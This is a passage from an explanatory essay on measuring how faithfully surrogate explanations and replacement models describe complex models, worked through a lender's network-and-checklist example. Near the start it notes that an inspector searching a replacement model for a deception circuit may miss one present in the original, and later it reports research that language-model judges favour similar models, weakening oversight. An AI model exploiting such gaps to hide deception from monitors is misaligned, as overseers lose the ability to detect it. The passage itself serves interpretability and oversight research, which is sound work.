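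This reply is harder to apply to the four-input network. The transcoder is right on all 16 valid inputs, so it will never mislead someone who only wants answers, but it will immediately mislead someone who wants to repair the network, remove an ability from it or monitor its second step. We could count an altered network as a new case, but then a faithful explanation has to predict the effects of changes inside the model as well as changes to its inputs.

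Safety checks can depend on this difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, describes an inspector who searches a replacement model for a circuit that produces deception and finds none. The original model could still contain one, because the replacement may reach the same outputs through a different mechanism. In the four-input network, an inspector who relied on the cross-layer transcoder would report that the second layer contains no mechanism.

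## How to measure the gap

An explanation can match all of a model's answers and still misdescribe how it works, and a fidelity score can hide large differences between kinds of cases. More informative measures need more than the two models' answers. Some require the true answers or another simple model for comparison, and others require a record of the student's training or access to its internals.

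We can try several of these measures on the second lender's 1,000 applicants. The network and the checklist were both right about 830 applicants, only the network was right about 90, only the checklist was right about 20, and both were wrong about 60. The two models agreed on 890 applicants, so the checklist's fidelity to the network is 89%.

### Where the student is right and where it is wrong

With the true answers, the lender can calculate fidelity separately for the network's right answers and its mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues did for circuits:

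agreement where the student is right = 830 / (830 + 90) = 90.2%

agreement where the student is wrong = 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%

The overall 89% is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often the network is right. Because the network is right 92% of the time, its mistakes barely affect the average. A checklist that matched the same 830 right answers but none of the mistakes would still have 83% fidelity.

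The figure for mistakes is also much less certain, because it comes from only 80 applicants. Its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) runs from about 65% to 84%, compared with 88% to 92% for the right answers. To estimate the figure for mistakes to within five percentage points, the lender would need about 290 mistakes, or about 3,600 applicants at this error rate.

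High agreement on mistakes doesn't prove that an explanation identifies their cause. Zhang and colleagues made a circuit reproduce more of GPT-2 small's naming mistakes by changing the values that stood in for the rest of the network. Shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many of them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. On yes/no questions, two unrelated models that are each 99% accurate agree 98% of the time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this when they compared image classifiers with people. Their measure, *error consistency*, starts from how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would both be right or both be wrong:

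expected agreement = 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.794

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.89 − 0.794) / (1 − 0.794) = 0.47

A score of 0 means the models' mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. Accuracy alone accounts for most of the lender's 89%.

Error consistency has a ceiling below 1 when the models differ in accuracy. Even if the checklist repeated every one of the network's mistakes, the two would still disagree on 7% of applicants, and the score would be only 0.66. The problem is worse with a very strong student. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the score is 0 whenever exactly one of the models is always right, so a surrogate that agreed with a perfect student on 99% of cases would still score 0.

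Klein and colleagues also give the score a more concrete meaning. Suppose the checklist copies the network's result, right or wrong, for some share of applicants, and is otherwise right or wrong at random. When the two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share copied. When they are not, the two numbers come apart, and for the lender a score of 0.47 corresponds to a share of 65%. (If we suppose instead that the network copied the checklist, the share is 38%, so the number can't tell us which model learned from the other.)

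To avoid this problem, Klein and colleagues recommend testing on equal numbers of cases that the reference model gets right and wrong. The lender can achieve the same thing by giving the network's 80 mistakes as much total weight as its 920 right answers. The formula then reduces to the two figures we started with:

balanced score = agreement where right + agreement where wrong − 1 = 0.902 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.65

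This version is more useful for judging a surrogate that is less accurate than its student, although it inherits the uncertainty in the 75%.

### Adding probabilities and different wrong answers

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different, and it ignores how confident each model is. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended it to cover both. Their measure, CAPA, first asks how often the two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For a question with options A, B and so on:

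overlap = p₁(A) × p₂(A) + p₁(B) × p₂(B) + …

The observed agreement is the average overlap across all questions. For the expected agreement, let m₁ and m₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the right option, and k the number of options:

expected agreement = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) / (k − 1)

The final step is the same as before, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). For yes/no answers without probabilities, CAPA equals error consistency.

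Suppose the lender sorts applicants into four risk grades, and the two models choose the same wrong grade for 36 of the 60 applicants they both get wrong. If we treat each model as certain of its answer, the observed agreement is 0.83 + 0.036 = 0.866 and the expected agreement is 0.782 + 0.012 / 3 = 0.786. CAPA is 0.37, while error consistency is still 0.47 because it counts all 60 as agreement.

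Comparing probabilities matters most when a choice is close. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, they pick different answers even though they are nearly identical. If one gives 99% and 1% and the other 51% and 49%, they pick the same answer with very different confidence. The overlap is about 0.5 in both cases. Overlap also increases with confidence, so a low score may mean that the models are unsure and not that they differ. Two identical models that both give 60% and 40% have an overlap of only 0.52.

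Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language models that grade or train other language models, and had three main findings:

- **Judges favour models like themselves.** Nine models graded the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the right answers. They gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).
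- **Students gain more from teachers unlike themselves.** Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the less similar a student was to its weaker teacher before training, the more it improved (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy).
- **Better models make more similar mistakes.** Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

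The second finding suggests a conflict between using a surrogate as a teacher and using the same surrogate as an explanation. The student tends to have the most to learn from the surrogate on tasks where the surrogate was initially a poor description of it.

### How much of the student's advantage the explanation keeps

The measures so far compare the explanation with the student. To find out whether it keeps what made the student worth using, we need a third model, the most accurate simple one that the lender can train directly on its repayment records:

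advantage recovered = (explanation's accuracy − baseline's accuracy) / (student's accuracy − baseline's accuracy)

Suppose this baseline is a small decision tree with 84% accuracy. The checklist then recovers (85 − 84) / (92 − 84), or 0.125 of the network's advantage. If a better search finds a tree with 87% accuracy, the same checklist scores (85 − 87) / (92 − 87), or −0.4. A carelessly chosen baseline can therefore make an explanation look good. The baseline should have the same size limit as the explanation, and the lender should try several kinds of baseline and choose among them without using the test data. Negative scores occur in practice, as with Eshbaugh's surrogates for concrete strength and house prices.

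Researchers have used ratios like this for decades. Domingos (1998) used bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. Voting improves accuracy but makes the combined model unreadable. Domingos had the combined model label many artificial examples, added the original data, and trained a single set of rules on all of it. On 26 data sets, these rules kept an average of 60% of the accuracy that bagging had gained over rules learned directly from the data. They were typically two to six times as long as the directly learned rules.

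Burns and colleagues report a metric called "performance gap recovered", which has the same form but measures the student, with the teacher as the baseline. A student that always agreed with its teacher would therefore score 0. When the surrogate is the teacher, a high score for the student counts against the surrogate as an explanation.

A serious weakness of advantage recovered is that an explanation can score well without resembling the student. Suppose the lender has time to correct the checklist's answers for 40 applicants. It could choose them from the 90 that only the network got right or the 60 that both models got wrong.

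| | Original checklist | Corrected where only the network was right | Corrected where both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| Advantage recovered (baseline 84%) | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Fidelity to the network | 89% | 93% | 85% |
| Share of the 90 reproduced | 0% | 44% | 0% |

Both corrections recover the same advantage, but the second makes the checklist a worse description of the network. The last row shows the difference most clearly. It gives the share of *student-only successes* (cases the student gets right and the original surrogate gets wrong) that the new explanation also gets right. The lender should report this share alongside the advantage recovered and fidelity, because reversing every answer on the original checklist would get all 90 of these cases right but nearly all the others wrong.

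Researchers often score a circuit by how strongly it favours the right answer on average, on a scale where 0 is an empty circuit and 1 is the full model. On the naming task, the hand-assembled circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 0.96 but matched only 15% of GPT-2 small's mistakes. Circuits from a method called Edge Pruning averaged 1.49, which means they favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. They matched only 11% of its mistakes.

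The ratio also becomes unstable when the network only slightly outperforms the baseline. If the network led by one point, or ten applicants, one more correct answer would change the ratio by 0.1.

### Training compute for replacement models

Language models choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so accuracy is a crude measure of how good a replacement model is. Researchers usually measure its loss instead, which here is the cross-entropy on ordinary text. But it is hard to tell whether a small rise in loss matters. An older solution was to compare it with the damage from setting the replaced activity to zero:

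loss recovered = 1 − (replacement's loss − original's loss) / (loss with zeros − original's loss)

Replacing activations with zeros can damage a model so badly that almost any other substitute scores well by comparison. If the original model's loss is 2 and zeros raise it to 12, a poor substitute with a loss of 2.5 still scores 95%, because it avoids 9.5 of the 10 points of added loss.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a more demanding comparison. A model's loss falls as it trains, so we can look up the point in training at which the original was as bad as the replacement is now:

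compute recovered = compute the original had used when it reached the replacement's loss / compute it used in total

OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the activity at one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced that activity with the autoencoder's output, the older score was 98.2%, but the loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The older score alone would suggest that almost nothing was missing.

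Few researchers have reported compute recovered since. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) did so in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for a method that splits a network's weights into many simple pieces and estimates how important each piece is for each prediction. They applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards. About 10,000 pieces were in use overall, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position in the text.

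| Pieces left on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each piece at a random strength, but never below its importance | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% is the least relevant figure for someone who wants to understand a prediction, because nobody can read 10,000 pieces at once. An explanation would list only the pieces that mattered, so the last two rows are the ones that apply to it. The results in those rows resemble Gao and colleagues' 10%, but Braun and colleagues replaced all the weight matrices in the layers of a tiny model, while Gao and colleagues replaced the activity at one layer of a very large one.

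The table also shows how sensitive the measure is near the end of training, when loss falls slowly. A rise of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. The measure is therefore good at exposing small defects, but a low percentage can exaggerate how different the two models' outputs would look to a reader. Braun and colleagues found that text from their reduced models mostly resembled the original model's.

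A bigger limitation is that loss compares the replacement's predictions with real text rather than with the original model's predictions, so two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions measures this difference directly and requires no true answers.

A replacement model can closely match the original's predictions without closely matching its internal activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement for Gemma 3 4B by keeping only some of the model's own neurons and training a linear correction to their output. It matched the original's predictions better than a transcoder replacement did, but matched its internal activity considerably less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That may be true of the text they tested, but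 it may not hold for other text. In Friedman and colleagues' bracket models, details that made no difference on familiar strings mattered on new ones.

### The explanation gap between gradients

Some explanations of image classifiers are heat maps that show how much each pixel affects the answer. The simplest is the *gradient*, the change in the model's output per unit change in each pixel. Raw gradients tend to look grainy, so many methods smooth them. One of these, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out that a smoothed heat map is really the gradient of a different, smoother model. In other words, the method explains a surrogate that nobody built deliberately. They define the *explanation gap* as the difference between the two models'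 gradients, added up over the data:

explanation gap = total of ‖student's gradient − surrogate's gradient‖²

Olah's Jacobian matching penalises the same kind of squared difference, which can be large even when the answers match.

The smoother model is usually implicit, which makes its gradient hard to measure directly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a stand-in. They calculate each heat map's average spatial frequency, a measure of how fine-grained it is, and take the difference from that of the raw gradient. For a small image classifier, the average frequency was 0.390 for the raw gradient and 0.286 for SmoothGrad, a gap of 0.104 (all figures are multiplied by 10,000). The gap was 0.097 for GradCAM and 0.007 for Integrated Gradients. For two larger networks trained on ImageNet, GradCAM had the largest gap of the methods tested.

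The stand-in measures a heat map's texture and ignores which part of the image it highlights. If one heat map highlighted a dog and another, equally grainy, highlighted the grass beside it, the gap between them would be about zero. A large gap is therefore a warning that the method has changed something, but a small gap is weak evidence of faithfulness. The values are meaningful only for comparing methods on the same data.

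Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried smoothing the network instead of the explanation. They trained a version of the small classifier with softer units in place of ReLUs. Its raw gradient scored 0.202, smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the original network, and its gap was zero because the gradient is computed directly from the network. However, the smoother network is a new student, so anyone who wanted to replace the old one with it would have to check how often the two networks give different answers.

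### A procedure

A lender that wants to know how well a checklist describes its network could proceed as follows:

1. **Set aside test cases.** Neither model, nor the baseline, should have seen them in training. Fidelity on training cases can be misleadingly high.
2. **Fill in the four cells.** From these, calculate the disagreement, the agreement where the network is right and where it is wrong, and the balanced score. If the explanation differs from the original checklist, add the advantage recovered and the share of student-only successes.
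3. **Repeat on shifted data.** Suitable tests include the most recent months, a region where the lender has just started work, and each large group of applicants. Report these results separately, because an average would hide a failure in any one of them.
4. **Retrain the network several times.** Change only the random starting weights and the order of the training data, and count how often the copies disagree with one another.
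5. **Calculate confidence intervals.** Draw 1,000 applicants at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping both models' answers for each applicant together. Recalculate every measure, do this a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
6. **Test the reasons.** Change one fact at a time and compare how the two models respond, since none of the counts above can detect a wrong reason behind a matching answer.

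The lender can judge the checklist's 11% disagreement with the network against how often retrained copies of the network disagree with each other. Suppose the copies are all about 92% accurate and any two of them disagree on 4% of applicants. Those differences come from chance in training, so no general account of what the network learned from the data could be expected to predict them. That makes 4% the floor, and the checklist is about seven points above it. If the copies disagreed on 11%, the checklist would describe the network as well as another copy does.

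The copies can also help sort the 110 misdescribed applicants. Suppose that for 85 of them every copy gives the same answer as the network in use, while for the other 25 the copies disagree with one another. The agreement on the 85 suggests that training reliably produces something the checklist lacks, so those cases are the best place to look for a missing rule. The network's answers for the other 25 may be due only to chance in one training run.

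This floor is a benchmark, not a strict minimum, because an exact copy of one particular network, such as the decision trees that Nguyen and colleagues extracted, never disagrees with that network. The floor also doesn't justify sending an applicant a wrong letter. The applicant wants to know why this network rejected them, and a letter that implies a different answer is false even if a retrained network would have given that answer.

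Confidence intervals matter most for the corrected scores. For the lender, error consistency is 0.47, with an interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.55 even with 1,000 applicants. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that intervals were about 0.2 wide with 400 cases, and wider for models that are nearly always right. When they added intervals to published comparisons between image classifiers and people, many of the reported differences between classifiers were no longer statistically significant. Small samples also bias the score downwards for very accurate models, because some samples contain no mistakes by one of the models and so score 0.

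### When the true answers are missing

The lender can measure disagreement and misfit without knowing the true answers. It can also calculate fidelity separately for each answer the network gives. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists this option for data in which one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose the network rejects 200 of the 1,000 applicants and the checklist rejects 150. With 110 disagreements, the checklist must accept 80 applicants that the network rejects and reject 30 that it accepts. So it matches the network on 770 of 800 acceptances (96%) but only 120 of 200 rejections (60%). Rejected applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation, yet the checklist matches the network on their cases far less often than the overall figure of 89% suggests. The lender can also calculate the precision of the checklist's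 rejecting rules, which is 80% because the network rejects 120 of the 150 applicants they reject.

We can also correct for chance without true answers by applying the correction to the models' answers themselves. This gives Cohen's kappa, the statistic behind error consistency, in its usual form. Given how often each model accepts, the expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, and the corrected score is (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.62. A checklist that accepted everyone would have 80% fidelity but a corrected score of 0. CAPA's observed agreement can also be calculated without true answers, but its expected agreement can't.

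None of these shows which model is right when they disagree. If the lender can investigate a few hundred cases, it should start with the 110 disagreements, where it will find that the network is right in 90 and wrong in 20. To estimate how many mistakes the models share, it also needs a random sample of the 890 agreements. If both models are wrong about 13 of 200 sampled applicants, the estimate is 13 / 200 × 890, or about 58 shared mistakes. The models then agree on an estimated 58 / (58 + 20), or 74%, of the network's mistakes, close to the true 75%. The lender has checked 310 cases instead of 1,000, but with only 13 shared mistakes in the sample, anything from about 63% to 83% is plausible.

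For text, having another language model supply the missing answers is risky, as Goel and colleagues show with their judges. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the student will mark them as correct, and the lender would then count a surrogate as wrong where it avoids those mistakes.

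## Explanations that describe both models

The second lender knows that its checklist gets the network's answer wrong for 110 of 1,000 applicants, but wants to keep it. No explanation that implies a single answer for every applicant can be fully faithful to both models. But an explanation can give no answer for some applicants, or give both models' answers where they differ.

### Leaving some cases unexplained

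Suppose the lender could identify those 110 applicants in advance and tell them only that the checklist doesn't explain their decision. For the other 890, the checklist's answer would match the network's. Both models are right about the same 830 of these, so the network's entire lead of 70 correct decisions comes from the cases left out. The explanation would never misstate the network's decision, but it would omit everything that makes the network more accurate than the checklist. The error terms in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs similarly mark part of a language model's computation as unexplained.

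The lender needs a simple test of whether the rules cover an applicant. *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees* (2024) describes a method that keeps rules only for regions where they classify well. Rules that cover more cases are usually harder to read.

If the network still makes the decisions, a rule can be wrong about a case it covers. A *hybrid model* avoids this by letting the rules decide the cases they cover. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019), each case goes first to a short set of rules. If a rule applies, it decides the case; otherwise, a black box does. Training balances three aims: few errors, few conditions in the rules, and high *coverage*, the share of cases that the rules decide.

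On census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, two rules with nine conditions covered 71.6% of people. The hybrid was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for its black box alone. On survey data about juvenile delinquency, two rules covered 80% of cases, and the hybrid was slightly more accurate than its black box (90.6% against 90.4%). On the other two data sets, rules could not cover so many cases with little or no loss of accuracy. In predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, the best black box was 77.4% accurate and the best readable model 67.8%, and the hybrids' accuracy fell steadily as coverage rose.

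The census result has two weaknesses. A decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves also scored 85.0%, so anyone satisfied with that accuracy could have used a readable model for every case. The second weakness is that both census rules predict low income, so every prediction of high income still comes from the black box without an explanation. Similarly, a lender whose rules covered only approvals would have no explanation to give the applicants it rejected.

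*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) presents a method that lets the user set a minimum coverage, then searches for the best list of rules that meets it. On two census-based data sets, rules could cover about 70% of cases while the hybrid stayed as accurate as the black box. On the COMPAS reoffending data, three rules about age and past crimes covered 42.7% of defendants, and a random forest handled the rest. This hybrid was 68.1% accurate, better than a forest alone, probably because simple rules overfit less.

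A hybrid makes its explanations true by using the rules, instead of the network, to decide the cases they cover. Suppose the rules cover 700 of the lender's 1,000 applicants, and the network would have disagreed with them about 30. All 700 explanations are true, but those 30 people get different decisions than the network would have given them. Wang and Lin say explicitly that their model replaces part of the black box and does not explain it. One of Ferry and colleagues' methods goes further by choosing the rules first and then training a new black box that concentrates on the remaining cases. The other 300 applicants still have no explanation, and Ferry and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts might have to check such decisions.

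Some groups may also receive explanations far more often than others. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of hybrids on three data sets and compared coverage by age, gender and race. In several cases, the gap between groups approached 100 percentage points, so rules decided nearly every case in one group and the black box decided nearly every case in another. Gaps tended to be largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one method on the COMPAS data, rules generally covered African-American defendants less often than other defendants.

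The researchers could shrink these gaps by rejecting any list of rules whose coverage differed by more than five points between groups in the training data. This had little effect on accuracy, but equally accurate hybrids still often sent the same person's case to different components. Whether an applicant gets an explanation can therefore depend on chance in training.

### Describing the difference

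The lender could also leave the checklist as it is and add exceptions, which are rules describing where the network gives a different answer. In a yes/no task, a reader can then work out the network's answer by reversing the checklist's answer wherever an exception applies. If the exceptions were perfect, the reader would have both models' answers for every applicant.

In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), Rida, Lesot and colleagues find exceptions by running two models on the same cases and labelling each case "agree" or "disagree". They then train a decision tree to predict these labels and keep the branches that predict disagreement as the exceptions. Two measures of the exceptions' quality are *precision*, the share of flagged cases on which the models disagree, and *recall*, the share of all disagreements that the exceptions flag.

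The researchers tested this on electricity price data. They trained one random forest on the earlier data, altered the later data, and trained a second forest on all the data. In the table, fidelity is how often the first forest's answer matches the second's. The table shows fidelity with and without reversing the first forest's answer where an exception applies. We estimated the figures without exceptions from the published averages.

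| Change to the later data | Exception rules | Precision | Recall | Fidelity without exceptions | Fidelity with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount added to some features | 3.4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 88–90% | 96% |
| Small random noise | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 94–95% | 95% |
| Small random noise | 61.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 94–95% | 93% |
| Values shuffled | 12.1 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 55% | 62% |
| Values shuffled | 549.6 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 55% | 59% |

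Three or four rules removed most of the disagreements when they were clustered, but even hundreds of rules captured them poorly when they were scattered, and the longer lists did worse than the shorter ones. The lender could probably describe its network's departures from the checklist if they mostly involved, say, self-employed applicants with long loans, but it would have much more trouble if they were spread over all kinds of applicant.

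In an artificial loan data set, the method produced four exceptions, all for salaries above about $170,800. Two of them apply only to people over 109 years old. The researchers had shifted the ages, salaries and education levels upwards to create the change, so the rules correctly point to its source.

Rida and colleagues compared two versions of the same kind of model, which is easier than comparing a checklist with a network. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) compared different kinds of model on 13 data sets. Their method grows two surrogate trees together, one for each model. The trees share tests until at least one model's answers can be completely sorted with at most one more test, and then they branch apart. Each exception is a set of conditions under which the two trees give different answers.

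Growing the trees with shared tests, rather than separately, reduced the average number of exceptions from 337 to 21. Precision hardly changed, but recall was 23% lower on average. A single tree trained directly on the disagreements, as in Rida and colleagues' method, produced even fewer exceptions. It did not differ significantly from the shared tree on a score that combines precision and recall. The shared tree has the advantage of showing each exception alongside the decisions the two models have in common.

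How well the exceptions worked varied widely. On the census income data, a neural network and a set of boosted trees disagreed on 20% of people. Eighteen exceptions had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.88, so applying them would leave the models' answers mismatched for only about 3% of people. On the same data, another neural network and a decision tree disagreed on 8% of people. This pair is more like a student and a surrogate, but the exceptions had a precision of only 0.46 and a recall of 0.16.

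In a yes/no task, if precision is below one half, reversing the tree's answer wherever an exception applies introduces more errors than it removes. Precision exceeded one half in nine of the 16 comparisons in Haldar and colleagues' main results. It averaged 0.65 for the pairs of models with the largest accuracy gap on each data set and 0.42 for the pairs with the smallest. That is encouraging for explaining a much stronger student, but the models in the large-gap pairs also disagreed more often, which makes high precision easier to achieve.

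Imprecise exceptions can still serve as warnings that the checklist may not describe the network in a particular case. A false warning reduces coverage somewhat but does not give anyone a false explanation. Recall therefore matters more than precision, and a recall of 0.16 would leave 84% of the disagreements without a warning. Haldar and colleagues tried adding further tests only in the regions where the trees differ, which on average raised precision by 11% but lowered recall by 15%.

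A list of exceptions can also reveal differences between two models that their accuracy would not. In one case, engineers had altered an advertising model because it predicted too many purchases by people who did not own their homes. Haldar and colleagues found that the altered model predicted purchases that the old one had not for such people outside the ages of 25 to 34.

Exceptions have to be written in terms of features that people can understand, such as age or savings. Haldar and colleagues leave images and language as an open problem, because a rule about individual pixels would mean little to a reader. *VERBA* (2025) uses language models to describe the differences between two models in ordinary prose, but someone also has to check that the prose predicts where the models differ. Even with perfect exceptions, the lender would know only what the network answers and would still have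 to test whether the stated reasons are right.

### Explaining one case at a time

The lender could keep the checklist as its general policy and attach a separate explanation of the network to each decision. One common method, LIME, fits a linear formula to the network's behaviour around each applicant. Such methods depend on the network behaving fairly smoothly, because a smooth curve looks almost straight from close up. But the network as a whole may not have a simple explanation, even if every individual decision does.

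Suppose each extra year of a loan raises the network's score by one point if the loan is secured and lowers it by one point if it isn't. For any one applicant, a one-line formula describes this effect exactly. But if half the loans are secured, the average effect is zero, and a summary based on averages would imply that loan length doesn't matter. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "phantom populations" for averages like this, which describe no actual group.

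Here, the lender can divide the loans into secured and unsecured and give a formula for each. *GRANITE* (2026) automates this kind of division by searching for regions where two explanations of the same model agree. It traces disagreement between the explanations to interactions between facts. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four methods for growing trees that split the cases into regions and fit a simple additive model in each.

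Dividing applicants into cases becomes impractical when many facts interact. Suppose each extra year raises the score if an odd number of ten yes/no facts hold and lowers it otherwise. Each applicant's explanation is still a one-line formula, but working out which formula applies is the parity problem again. A decision tree that tests one fact at a time needs 1,024 leaves to solve it.

Real models may rarely be this awkward. In *ExplainReduce*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) report that for many problems, as few as five local explanations can replace hundreds. Their method first picks the formula that comes close enough to the student's answer in the most cases. It then keeps adding the formula that covers the most further cases until it has the number the user wants. The resulting set is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many cases as the best possible set of that size. The researchers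 had noticed in earlier work that the formula for one case often works almost as well for its neighbours, which explains why so many formulas are redundant.

However, the method counts a case as covered if any of the chosen formulas comes close to the student's answer, and it assigns each case to the formula that comes closest. This requires already knowing the student's answer. For a new applicant, someone would need a separate rule for choosing among the five formulas, and that rule could be long. In the example with ten interacting facts, two formulas cover everyone, but choosing between them still requires the large tree. On a yes/no task, even an empty explanation could score well, because the formulas "always accept" and "always reject" would together cover every applicant.

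Seppäläinen and colleagues note that many local formulas can fit the same case about equally well, so a different set of five might match the student's answers as closely but yield different explanations.

Local explanations are most useful to an applicant who wants to know about one decision, if someone has checked their fidelity for similar applicants. They are much less useful to an auditor, who could read a thousand of them without learning how the network treats applicants in general. They also describe only the network, so they don't make the checklist a better account of it.

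### Accepting a useful simplification

The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is false, but the law predicts the pressure of most gases well under ordinary conditions and helps students understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Philosophers of science call a deliberate falsehood like this an *idealization*, and some, including Will Fleisher, defend surrogate models on the same grounds. On this view, the checklist can help people understand the network even though their outputs differ for 11% of applicants.

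Rudin objects that a perfectly faithful explanation would just be the original model, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. The first claim needs a small qualification, because an exact copy can take another form, like the decision trees that Nguyen and colleagues extracted from small networks. But if an exact copy were easy to read, the lender could replace the network with it. Defenders of idealization can accept the second claim, since they hold that an explanation can be wrong somewhere and still be worth having.

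Whether they are right depends on what the explanation is for. The network rejects 80% of the applicants that the checklist rejects, but only about 9% of those that the checklist accepts. The checklist's conditions therefore identify a real pattern in the network's decisions, which could help a manager plan. But the checklist is too inaccurate to explain individual decisions. If the lender based its rejection letters on it, 30 of the 150 letters would explain rejections that the network never made, and the checklist would give no reason for 80 other rejections that the network did make.

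The comparison with physics also has a weakness. Engineers know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressures and low temperatures, so they can avoid using it there. But someone reading a checklist usually has no guide to where it fails or what it leaves out.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how much leaving facts out of an explanation can affect trust in a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. Its rules were readable, so they could show it to experts in law and criminal justice and ask whether the experts trusted it. They also built an explanation that left out race and gender and included facts the experts would expect, such as previous time in jail and failures to appear in court. Within those limits, they selected rules that were easy to read and closely matched the model's answers. Experts who saw this explanation were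 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as experts who saw the model itself.

High fidelity did not prevent this because other facts that correlate with race and gender can stand in for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with 100% fidelity can mislead in this way. They also use the triangle inequality to show when a misleading explanation must exist. Suppose an ordinary readable explanation disagrees with the original model on 5% of cases.

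1. Find the best model that doesn't use race or gender. Suppose it disagrees with the original on 3% of cases.
2. The ordinary explanation then disagrees with this new model on at most 5% + 3% = 8%, so the best readable explanation of the new model does too.
3. Remove race and gender from that explanation as well. Suppose this adds another 1% of disagreement, giving at most 9%.
4. Compare the result with the original model. The disagreement is at most 9% + 3% = 12%.

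An explanation that hides the use of race and gender would therefore have at least 88% fidelity. An auditor who accepted any explanation with fidelity above 85% could not rule it out. When race and gender are easier to reconstruct from other facts, the 3% shrinks and the omission becomes harder to detect from answers alone.

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanation to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary surrogates mislead people. A method designed to keep rules short could still drop race by accident if another fact predicted the answers almost as well. The experts needed to know which facts the model used, but the explanation could only give a fair account of which defendants the model rated as risky.

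An idealization is therefore safest when it comes with a statement of what it leaves out, where it fails and what people can use it for. Adding "This checklist matches the network for 89% of applicants" helps, but a rejected applicant still can't tell whether their own case is among the other 11%.

### Which approaches answer the question

The lender wants to keep both its checklist and its network, and to have an explanation that is true of each. Of these approaches, only a list of exceptions leaves both models unchanged and also describes the cases where the network does better. This works if the exceptions are short and accurate, which is most likely when the cases where the two models disagree are clustered.

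If they are scattered, the lender can mark the affected regions as unexplained. This is only a partial answer, because the remaining explanation can be true of both models but doesn't explain why the network performs better.

The other approaches answer a different question. A hybrid model gives true explanations for the cases its rules cover, but only because the rules replace the network's decisions in those cases. Local explanations describe how the network treats applicants similar to a given one, and they no longer use the checklist. Treating the checklist as an idealization keeps both models but lowers the standard, because the checklist then has to convey only the network's general pattern, rather than give its answer in each case. A manager may reasonably accept that standard, but an applicant who asks why the network rejected them should not have to accept it.
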